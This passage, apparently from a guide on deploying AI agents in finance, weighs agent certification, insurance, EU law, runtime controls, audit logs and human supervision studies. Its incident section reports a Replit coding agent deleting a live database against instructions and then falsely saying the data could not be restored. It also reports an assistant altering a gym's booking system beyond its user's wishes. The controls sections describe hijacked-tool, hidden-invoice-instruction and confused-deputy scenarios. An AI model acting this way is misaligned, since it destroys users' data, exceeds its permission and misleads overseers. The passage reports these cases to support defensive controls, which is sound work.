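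AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one, which one to submit, and with which tools and data. The vendor of the invoice agent could certify a version that only reads invoices and then sell one that also pays them. In early 2026, AIUC added a scoping questionnaire that depends on an agent's capabilities. This may limit the vendor's choices, but a buyer still has to compare the certified version with the one on sale.

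Vendors choose their auditor too, and auditors compete for repeat business. Accountants have already seen how this can weaken SOC 2. In an April podcast, the Journal of Accountancy (2026) discussed technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" reports, which Zeltser says have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high.

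Companies commonly pay for their own assessments, including financial audits and ISO certification. AIUC's arrangement is more unusual in how many roles it combines. AIUC also helps vendors fix their gaps before it tests them, whereas international rules forbid a body that certifies management systems from also offering consultancy on them. Schellman says that it acts as an assessor and never as an adviser, but that describes only Schellman's part of the process.

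Whether AIUC's help makes the certificate less useful depends on how vendors use that help. Suppose 100 agents apply and 50 are safe. The tests pass 45 of the safe agents and 15 of the unsafe ones, so 75 percent of certified agents are safe. Now suppose AIUC's advice helps 15 more of the agents that were unsafe to pass. The safe share falls to 60 percent if their vendors only learned to satisfy the tests, but rises to 80 percent if they fixed the agents. Either way, 75 agents are certified, so a buyer can't tell which happened from the number of certificates.

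Other companies have more than one role in the scheme. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its agents had earned the certificate and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. KPMG joined the group of security leaders that helps shape the standard when it received its certificate. Industry experts often help write standards, and their knowledge is useful, but their involvement means that some of the companies most willing to praise AIUC-1 have an interest in its success.

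Zeltser treats the audit report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. He recommends that buyers look closely at the safety and society groups, where a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documents alone.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. If it certified and insured an error-prone payment agent, for example, it would pay the resulting claims.

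The argument has some force, but it applies only if the vendor buys the insurance, the policy covers the loss, and AIUC bears a substantial part of the cost. Many companies that design and sell insurance do so on behalf of a larger insurer, which pays the claims and may pass some of the cost to a reinsurer. The seller then loses future commission and perhaps a share of profits, but not the full amount of the claim. Schellman's and KPMG's announcements both describe AIUC as providing insurance, but neither names the company that would pay the claims.

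A deployer might also recover much less than it lost, even if the vendor is insured. Suppose the certified invoice agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster. The vendor has liability insurance, but its contract caps its liability to the deployer at one year's fees, or $60,000. Even if the policy covers this type of fraud, the deployer would normally receive no more than $60,000 and would bear the other $340,000. If AIUC carried 10 percent of the insured loss, it would pay $6,000, or 1.5 percent of the deployer's total loss. These figures are invented for illustration.

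Exclusions weaken the incentive further. An insurer loses nothing on a risk that its policy excludes, so it has no insurance reason to test for that risk. Before counting on a vendor's policy, the finance team should ask whether it covers:

- payments that the agent made because a fraudster deceived it
- ordinary mistakes with no attacker, such as paying the same invoice twice
- losses after the vendor changed the model or added a tool
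- the deployer's own losses, as well as claims against the vendor

A certificate does not contain the answers, which depend on the individual policy. The finance team may need its own insurance, and if so, it should tell the insurer that an agent will make payments.

An insurer may also have a reason to measure risk accurately but not to reject risky agents, because it can cover a weak agent at a higher premium. A buyer would then learn more from the premium than from the certificate, since two agents that both passed could have very different premiums. A finance team could reasonably ask competing vendors what they pay for the same amount of cover.

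### Certificates that software can read

A PDF certificate has little effect on what an agent can do. If AIUC tested an agent that had no payment tools and the vendor later adds one, the certificate does not stop the agent from using it. Some researchers have therefore proposed certificates that software can read and compare with the agent's actual settings.

Tuan and Sanyal, who defined the operational envelope as five sets of limits, proposed such a document in June 2026, called a Trust Certificate. Its verdict can be approved, conditional or rejected. In the finance team's case, an approved agent might be allowed to pay matched invoices by itself. An agent with a conditional verdict might prepare payments for a clerk to release, and a rejected one would have no access to the accounting system. The company's permission software could read the verdict and set access accordingly.

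This would make a certificate more useful but would not make the underlying tests more convincing. At Tuan and Sanyal's pass mark of 95 percent, an agent that got 29 of 30 cases right (96.7 percent) would pass, yet the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate would be only about 85 percent. Software that read "approved" could not account for this uncertainty unless the certificate also gave the number of cases and the lower bound.

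An autonomy certificate would be narrower, covering only how much an agent may do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed the idea in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent could operate in a particular environment. Their five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the approver level, for example, the agent works alone but asks for permission in certain situations, as the invoice agent does when it asks a manager to approve payments above $50,000.

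Such a certificate would suit the invoice agent better than a simple pass, because the same agent can be safe with a clerk's approval and unsafe without it. But the result depends on the company as well as the agent. An agent certified to work with an approver at a company where clerks check each payment carefully might do much worse at one where they click "approve" without reading. An outside body would therefore have to examine the people and software around the agent, which would make certification slower and harder to transfer from one customer to another.

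### What European law requires

AIUC-1, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, although a large customer may insist on them. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the European market. The provider must show that the system meets requirements in areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy, security and human oversight.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A vendor that advertises in 2026 that its agent is fully assessed under the high-risk rules is therefore describing early preparation, and a buyer should ask what the assessment consisted of.

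Most agents in finance departments will not need a certificate. The Act's requirements depend mainly on how a company uses a system, not on how autonomous it is or how much money it handles.

| Agent's job | Likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Matching supplier invoices and scheduling payments | No |
| Changing program code | Usually no |
| Answering routine questions about deliveries | Usually no |
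| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' performance | Yes |
| Assessing whether a person qualifies for a loan | Yes |
| Setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |

The Act makes an exception for systems in the listed areas that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not materially influence a decision. A program that converts job applications to a common format might qualify. The exception does not apply to systems that build profiles of individual people.

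Small changes can move an agent into the high-risk category. If the finance team let its invoice agent assign difficult cases to clerks in turn, this would probably raise no problem. But if the agent assigned them according to each clerk's past mistakes and speed, it might be allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour, which is one of the listed uses. A company that repurposes an ordinary agent in this way can take on the provider's legal duties, even though another company built the agent.

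For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and regulated products follow the procedures in their own safety laws. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An AIUC-1 certificate can therefore involve more independent testing than a legally required assessment, although a provider that signs a false declaration faces legal penalties.

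Technical standards can make compliance easier to show. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, notes that the EU cited EN 18286:2026 in its Official Journal on October 14, 2026. This standard covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. A provider that follows a standard cited in the Journal is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

An AIUC-1 certificate does not create a legal presumption that an agent complies with the AI Act. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 puts emerging AI laws such as the Act into practice. Both involve logs and security tests, so certification may save a vendor some work. But a vendor of recruitment agents with an AIUC-1 certificate would still have to complete the assessment the Act requires.

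### Reading the invoice agent's certificates

Suppose a vendor offers the finance team an invoice agent with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate from September. The team should first check the scope of the AIUC-1 audit. Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly test results. The team learns that AIUC tested the agent on the vendor's own cloud, with a particular Claude model and tools for reading invoices and drafting payments.

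The finance team instead plans to run the agent on the company's own servers with an open-weight model and let it send matched payments without a clerk. The tests may still be evidence about unchanged parts of the scaffold, such as a filter for instructions hidden in invoices. They are poor evidence about how the new model responds when an attack gets past the filter, and they don't cover the payment tool. The SOC 2 report describes controls in a cloud that the company will not use.

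A deployer that takes more control can therefore lose some of the benefit of its vendor's certificates. It may have to commission tests of its own version or, like KPMG, get its own agent certified. If the deployer rented the agent exactly as AIUC tested it, the certificates would cover much more of what it used, but it would depend more on the vendor.

Even if the versions match, different questions need different evidence:

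| The finance team's question | What the vendor's documents can show | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Will the vendor protect our invoices? | The SOC 2 report describes controls and any failures the accountant found | A check that the report covers this service and period |
| Can a supplier trick the agent with a hidden instruction? | The AIUC-1 report covers attacks of this kind | Tests with the team's own tools and permissions |
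| Does the agent follow our 2 percent rule? | Nothing specific | Tests on past invoices with known outcomes |
| How many invoices must clerks review? | Nothing specific | A qualification test on unseen cases |
| Who pays for a wrong payment? | Nothing reliable | The contract and insurance policy |
| Will the agent behave the same after an update? | Quarterly results show how later versions did | Notice of changes and the team's own retests |

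The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not in the table because it is more general. It concerns whether the vendor is organised well enough to deal with problems that nobody has found yet, which matters for a supplier the company may use for years. If two vendors' agents perform equally well, the certificate is a reason to prefer the vendor that holds it, but it can't make up for a worse result on the company's own invoices.

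Certificates are most useful early in a purchase. The finance team could use them to reduce ten vendors to three and then test those three thoroughly. The team should be careful about rejecting a vendor only because it has no AIUC-1 certificate, since the scheme is new and a small vendor may have spent the money on its own tests. Such a vendor should be able to provide the test cases, the number of failures and the exact version it tested. If it can, the team may learn more from those results than from a competitor's certificate alone.

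## Identity, permissions and records for running agents

A certificate describes an agent as it was when somebody tested it. Once the agent is paying suppliers, the company also needs controls on each payment: a way to tell which agent is acting, a permission limited to the job, software that checks every action before it takes effect, and a record auditors can use. These controls have to sit outside the agent because the agent might not follow its instructions.

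### Instructions without enforcement

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online service for writing and running programs. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his approval. It deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly told him the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

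Lemkin's instruction was just more text in the model's input. The agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database, and no other software stopped the command. Separating the databases and giving the agent no credentials for the live one prevents such a deletion whatever the model does.

In a smaller incident in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant also exceeded its user's wishes. It altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

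Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Microsoft sells security software, so it would gain if companies took this advice. But finance departments already treat their staff this way. A clerk who adds a new supplier, however honest, usually can't also release the first payment. An agent needs tighter limits than a clerk because it can repeat a mistake on hundreds of invoices before anyone notices.

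### One payment from request to record

Suppose invoice 1047 arrives with the agreed price this time: 40 pump seals at $50, or $2,000 in total. With good controls, the payment would go like this:

1. The agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key that no other agent or employee uses. The company's registry lists the key as the invoice agent's and names the finance manager as the agent's owner.
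2. The permission system issues a credential for this job. It lets the agent read invoice 1047 and search orders and warehouse records, and it expires after ten minutes.
3. The agent finds the matching order and asks to pay $2,000 to the supplier's usual account.
4. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, looks up the order, the delivery and the bank account. They all match, and the ledger shows no earlier payment for the invoice.
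5. The program issues a second credential, valid only for this payment, and the accounting system schedules it.
6. The program records the request, the rule it applied, the result, and the versions of the model and scaffold. The agent cannot edit the record.

The fourth step, runtime enforcement, works only if the program looks up the facts itself. If it relied on the agent's statement that the goods had arrived, an agent could skip the warehouse check and still get its payment through. The program can also enforce only the rules someone has written, so if no rule covers budgets, the agent can still charge the pump seals to the wrong department.

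In May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommended most of these measures in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise companies to give each agent its own keys, refuse any key not in the registry, and have a central service check identity and permission for every request. They also recommend credentials that expire when the task is done, and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

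One of the agencies' invented scenarios resembles the finance team's situation. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

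If an attacker took over the invoice agent's warehouse search tool instead, the stolen credential would give them read-only access for only a few minutes. The attacker could still make the tool report deliveries that never happened, so the checking program needs its own connection to the warehouse database.

In another scenario, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use account functions that should require a new check, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request prevents this misuse of account functions, and running the agents in separate environments makes it harder for the attacker to reach the others.

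The agencies also warn about the "confused deputy", a program with many permissions that carries out a request for somebody with few. In their example, a person outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A company can prevent this by requiring that both the agent and the person asking have permission for the action. That doesn't fully protect the invoice agent, because many of its jobs start with an email from a supplier, who has no permissions in the company, so the agent's own permissions have to be narrow.

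### Network limits, protected logs and an off switch

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the NCSC wants each agent to have an identity separate from any human user's, limited permissions, short-lived credentials and tamper-proof logs.

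The NCSC's August advice recommends blocking all network connections by default where possible and allowing only those on a list. If a list is too rigid, a proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can hold other connections until a person approves them. DIGIT reports that the NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external access with the model running locally.

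Only a company that hosts its own model can reach the strictest level. A finance team that rents a model has to allow a connection to the model's developer, but it can block everything else. If the agent followed a hidden instruction to upload supplier records to an unfamiliar website, the connection would fail. Email needs a separate limit, since an agent that can write to anyone can send the same records as an attachment. The team could restrict the agent to emailing addresses already in its supplier list.

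Logs need protection from the agent as well as from outsiders. The joint guidance recommends running agents without write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Because the agent can't write to the logs, software outside it has to write the entries. The log can also include the agent's own account of what it did, as a claim to check against the other records.

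The NCSC also says a company should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. To do this, the finance team should revoke the agent's credentials, stop the scaffold, and cancel payments that the agent has scheduled but the bank has not yet sent. Without the cancellations, the bank could keep sending money for days after the agent stopped. Sending the agent a message to stop is not enough, because it may be in the middle of a task or may ignore the message. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted by Professional Security, says somebody must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". Somebody therefore has to be on call when an agent works at night.

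The NCSC also advises companies to make it easy for other organisations to see whose agent is contacting them. A supplier that receives 400 identical questions can then call the company running the agent.

The joint guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a much stricter limit that many companies will find inconvenient. Invoices contain bank details and a payment can be hard to recover, so a finance team that took this literally would at most let the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release. The agencies were writing for organisations that include defence bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and a company paying small amounts to familiar suppliers may reasonably accept more risk. It should make that decision deliberately and limit how much money the agent can move in a day.

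### The five decisions in AARM

A program that checks an agent's actions handles uncertain cases badly if it can only allow or block them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for checking programs with five possible decisions. The compliance company Vanta donated the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance in April (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*).

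| Decision | What the software does | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Carries out the action as requested | The agent pays a matched invoice for $2,000 |
| Deny | Blocks the action | The agent tries to change a supplier's bank account |
| Modify | Carries out a changed version | The agent schedules a payment for today, and the software moves it to the due date |
| Step up | Asks a person to approve the action | The agent asks to pay $75,000 |
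| Defer | Holds the action until more information is available | The warehouse system is down, so the software cannot confirm delivery |

The decision depends on the action and on what happened earlier in the session:

decision = π(a, C)

Here π is the company's policy, a is the requested action, including its details and the identity behind it, and C is the context. After each action, the software updates the context:

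Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

It adds the action aₙ, its output oₙ and derived information δₙ, such as how sensitive the data was. This helps prevent harm from a series of individually permitted steps. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to read a supplier's bank details and to email other suppliers, but doing one after the other could leak the details. A rule that uses the context can block outside emails once the agent has read confidential data.

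The context can also justify an action that the policy normally blocks. In Errico's example, an agent may delete database records because the user asked it to clean up test data. To detect an agent that has strayed from its task, the software can compare the meaning of each action with the original request. This would help less with invoices, because the original request is nearly always "process this invoice", and a fraudulent letter asking the company to update a supplier's bank account sounds like part of that job. The agent's operational envelope is safer here because it bans changes to bank accounts whatever the context. AARM calls actions banned in this way "forbidden".

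Another weakness is that AARM builds up context only within a session. If the agent handles each invoice in a new session, a supplier could split a $75,000 bill into two invoices of $37,500, and neither session would show a payment above the $50,000 limit. To catch this, the rule has to use the ledger to add up recent payments to the same supplier.

The location of the checking program also matters. Errico compares four options:

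- A gateway between the agent and its tools sees each request clearly, but misses any connection that goes around it.
- Code inside the scaffold sees the most context, including the user's original request, but a bug or an overlooked tool can bypass it.
- Monitoring in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it sees low-level events such as a network connection, and cannot tell a payment from a search.
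- A vendor that hosts the agent can let customers attach their own rules, but customers have to trust that the vendor applies them to every action.

The finance team could give a gateway the only password to the payment system, so an agent that bypassed the gateway couldn't pay anyone. If the vendor hosts the whole agent and offers no way to attach rules, the team can still add checks to its own accounting system.

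Products that follow the specification are new. In August the software company Airia (2026) said that fewer than ten platforms worldwide, including its own, had achieved AARM conformance. Vendors qualify by submitting evidence to the specification's working group, under the rules in Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026). The product must be able to make all five decisions and must produce a tamper-evident record of each. Conformance doesn't measure how often the product makes the wrong decision, which depends heavily on the buyer's own rules.

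Other outside assessments have similar limits. FIOR, a British start-up, sells a gateway that gives each agent a certificate tied to the hardware it runs on. An approved test laboratory examined 72 of the company's security claims under an NCSC method and found none unmet. Biometric Update points out that the process tests whether the product can protect itself, not whether it stops every kind of harmful agent behaviour. FIOR says no information leaves the customer's systems, but the assessment report describes outgoing connections to a control service that FIOR hosts. A company buying the gateway for sovereignty should ask what those connections carry and whether the gateway keeps working without them.

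### What hardware attestation proves

A signed record shows which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its content is true. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a small signed receipt for AI decisions and claims only that an outsider can verify what the issuer's key attested, without trusting the issuer's other systems. If the issuer's software signed "policy checked" without checking anything, the signature would still be valid.

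Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence of which software ran. When a protected machine starts, its processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A verifier then compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. If somebody has removed the 2 percent rule from the program, the fingerprints differ.

Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for records based on such evidence. OPAQUE, which sells technology to protect data during processing, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced in August that it would govern TRACE. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links the machine's environment, the software, the policies, the types of data and the tools an agent used. The format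 should work across cloud providers and a company's own machines, so the finance team could change hosts without changing how its auditor checks records.

OPAQUE argues that companies running open-weight models need this evidence too. Having the weights and the servers gives a company control, but doesn't prove to anyone else that the approved model ran unmodified or that the required policies applied. This is a sales argument, but it is correct. An administrator could replace the model file, and the bank would have only the company's word that the file was unchanged.

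Attestation leaves several gaps:

- The fingerprint covers only the software that the machine measured. If the scaffold loads new instructions later, they need their own measurement.
- A record from the finance team's server says nothing about a rented model on the developer's servers, unless the developer provides attestation as well.
- Approved software can contain mistakes, and attestation proves that the mistakes ran unmodified.
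- The verifier has to trust the chipmaker, even if the company owns the machines.

A payment can be wrong even when its record is complete. Suppose a warehouse worker scans 40 pump seals as delivered when the box contains only 30. The approved agent, following the approved policy, pays $2,000 for 40. The record would correctly show which software ran, which rules applied and what the warehouse database contained, but not whether $2,000 was the right amount. An investigator could use it to help rule out tampering and look for the mistake in the warehouse.

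### Whether logs can answer an investigator's questions

Companies often assume that they can explain an agent's decision because they have a log of it. Solozobov tests this assumption in *DEMM-Bench*, published in June 2026. The benchmark breaks the explanation of a decision into eight questions, which the finance team could apply to its $2,000 payment:

| Question | What the record should contain |
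|---|---|
| Who acted? | The invoice agent's identity, backed by its key |
| On whose authority? | The finance manager's approval for the agent to pay matched invoices |
| What happened? | The payment requested and the payment made |
| Which rule applied? | The version of the payment policy in force that day |
| What was the decision based on? | The invoice, order and delivery record |
| What data and systems did the agent use? | Every record it read or changed |
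| Which versions were running? | The model, instructions and tools |
| How strong is the evidence? | Whether each item is signed or repeatable, or only the agent's statement |

Solozobov created 64 artificial cases using eight kinds of record, such as activity traces, signed delegations of authority and logs from software that blocks tool calls. He left some cases complete and removed or corrupted something in the others, for instance by deleting the policy, making two records conflict about who acted, or keeping only the final action. He then measured how often simple checks passed insufficient evidence.

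Checking only that a trace existed led to this mistake in 75 percent of cases, as did checking that records were in a valid format. Checking for a signed or tamper-evident ledger led to it in 50 percent. The ledger result matters because vendors often advertise tamper-evident logs. Such a log can prove that nobody changed the entry "payment approved" and still not show who approved the payment or under which policy.

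Solozobov also tried a program that examined each of the eight properties separately. It never classified insufficient evidence as sufficient, but its accuracy across the properties averaged only 56.25 percent. A program that rejected every record would also have avoided that error, so avoiding it is only weak evidence that the program works well.

Seven of the benchmark's eight conditions damage the evidence on purpose, so a check that accepts nearly everything will fail often. The cases are also synthetic, and fixed rules rather than human investigators determined the correct answers. The percentages therefore do not estimate how many companies have inadequate logs. The list of questions is more useful to a deployer than the scores. The finance team could pick ten past payments, give the logs to somebody who wasn't involved, and see which of the eight questions that person can answer for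 each payment.

Keeping everything also causes problems. The joint guidance warns that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. The logs also contain suppliers' bank details. The team could keep a short structured record of every payment for as long as its auditors require, and delete the full text of each run sooner.

### Delay, false blocks and growing permissions

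The delay from these checks hardly matters for invoices. If the agent makes 12 tool calls per invoice and each check takes a fifth of a second, an invoice takes 2.4 seconds longer. The delay may matter more for a coding agent, since Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. At 300 calls a minute, one after another, the same checks would double the time the work takes. A company can reduce the delay by using a fast local check for reading files and slower checks only for actions that change something.

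An outage is more disruptive because AARM forbids products from letting actions through unchecked when the policy service fails, so every payment stops until the service returns. This is the safe choice, but suppliers still need to be paid. The finance team needs a way for clerks to make urgent payments by hand during an outage, with the usual approval above $50,000.

False blocks also take up staff time. Suppose the agent requests 10,000 payments a month, of which 20 would break a rule. The software catches 18 of these and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others, or about 100. Staff must then handle about 118 blocked payments, of which only about one in seven would have broken a rule. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly 20 hours a month. Many false blocks have simple causes, such as a supplier whose name differs slightly between two systems, and the team can correct the data without relaxing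 the rule.

A team may be tempted instead to give the agent wider permissions so that it stops getting blocked. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, the company grants its agent broad access "to reduce friction". Permissions also tend to accumulate. Someone may let the invoice agent edit supplier records for a one-week data clean-up and forget to remove the access afterwards. The team can prevent this by giving every extra permission an expiry date and by comparing what the agent is allowed to do with what it has done in the past month. If it has not edited a supplier record since the clean-up, it no longer needs that permission.

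## How people supervise agents in a team

The software around an agent can enforce only written rules, so people still have to find the invoice agent's other mistakes and decide the cases that the rules reserve for them, such as payments above $50,000. But in experiments from 2026, supervisors often approved an agent's mistakes even when the evidence was in front of them. A company therefore has to test its supervisors as well as its agent.

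### Five forms of supervision

A person can approve each action, review finished work, take over doubtful cases, check a random sample, or watch the agent and stop it if necessary. The table shows the estimated time each would take for 10,000 invoices a month. A full review takes an estimated five minutes, which costs $3 if a clerk costs $36 an hour.

| Form | What the person sees | Time per month | Errors it tends to miss |
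|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One request, such as "schedule $2,000 to this supplier" | 56 hours, at ten seconds for each of two actions per invoice | Requests that look normal by themselves, such as payment for goods that never arrived |
| Reviewing finished work | The invoice, order, delivery record and ledger entry | 830 hours | Steps the agent skipped without affecting the result |
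| Taking over doubtful cases | Invoices that the agent or a rule has picked out | 250 hours, at a 30 percent review rate | Mistakes the agent makes with confidence |
| Checking a random sample | The full record of 200 invoices | 17 hours | Most individual errors, and nearly all rare ones |
| Watching with power to stop | A live list of the agent's actions | 160 hours, if the agent runs only in office hours | Anything that looks ordinary at one invoice a minute |

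Approving each action takes more work than it seems to, because nobody can check a delivery record in the few seconds each decision takes. The finance team would probably combine several forms of supervision. A manager could approve each large payment, clerks could handle the cases referred to them under the oversight policy, and somebody could check 200 of the accepted invoices each month. Without that sample, the team would not learn how often the agent is confident and wrong.

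The timing of a check also matters. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) typically dealt with an agent's error by reading its history from the beginning, finding the mistake, correcting it and redoing the work. That takes a long time if they look only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task alone. *When Should Users Check?* proposes spacing checks according to the agent's accuracy and the time each check and correction takes. For an invoice, one check between matching the order and sending the payment would catch most mistakes while they are still easy to reverse.

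*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and lets the user edit its plan before it starts. Editing each plan suits long, one-off tasks. Invoices follow nearly the same plan every time, so the finance team can approve that plan once, when it writes the agent's operational envelope.

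### Owner, reviewer and someone who can stop the agent

A person using an agent often has to do several jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists pursuing the original goal, granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe, and foreseeing its consequences. A company can divide these jobs among its staff.

The finance manager owns the invoice agent, sets its limits and the oversight policy, reads the monthly error figures and answers for the results. Accounts clerks review the agent's work. They need the authority to reject a payment without asking the manager, and enough time to open the documents. A clerk who started the agent on a batch of invoices should not be the only reviewer of that batch.

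Any clerk should be able to pause an agent's payments, because someone who notices 50 identical transfers may have only minutes to act. An engineer on call then shuts the agent down. Only the agent's owner should be able to restart it, and only once the team knows the cause. Each of these roles needs a deputy.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated result and discount evidence against it.

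Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

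The testers had less reason to be careful than employees would, because the projects were not their own. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The finance team still has reason to worry, because if two clerks shared 20,000 approvals a month, each would answer nearly 500 a day and pass the 50th within the first hour.

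In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not proof of carelessness. But the difference suggests that people examine a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, more closely than the hundredth technical command they are asked to approve.

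Inconvenience makes automation bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer. If a clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the finance team should expect the clerk to reject fewer incorrect invoices. Rejecting should be as quick as approving, and the clerk can add a reason later.

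### How often reviewers find hidden mistakes

A dangerous command is visible in the request, but many of an agent's mistakes look like good work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find such mistakes. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

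Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

People with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave AI long tasks did no better than people who rarely did. For the finance team, these results suggest choosing reviewers who know invoices well over reviewers who know the agent well.

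A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The catch rate also rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. Showing clerks the errors they missed is still easy enough to try.

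In this study, participants who caught the defect spent 62 percent of their time without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. The first group may have been reading. Managers who judge clerks by how busy they look, such as by counting clicks or invoices per hour, could therefore reward those who check least.

The finance team can measure how often its clerks catch errors by adding invoices with known errors to their queue, with a block that stops any real payment. If the clerks catch 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75 percent, but the true rate could be from about 51 to 91 percent. The team would need several months of tests to notice a moderate decline. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, because a clerk who learns to spot an absurd supplier name may still miss a duplicate payment.

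### Showing the agent's reasons

Agents often describe their steps to the reviewer, on the assumption that this makes errors easier to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this assumption in three studies with 12 people each.

In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, the basket held three items. The participant believed this, although the browser showed two.

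The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a view linking statements to their sources, and a list of the task's requirements. People found the most errors with the list of requirements and the fewest with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with 12 people. They also became 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A better display may therefore save time without catching more errors, and a company that surveyed its reviewers could mistake their confidence for improved accuracy.

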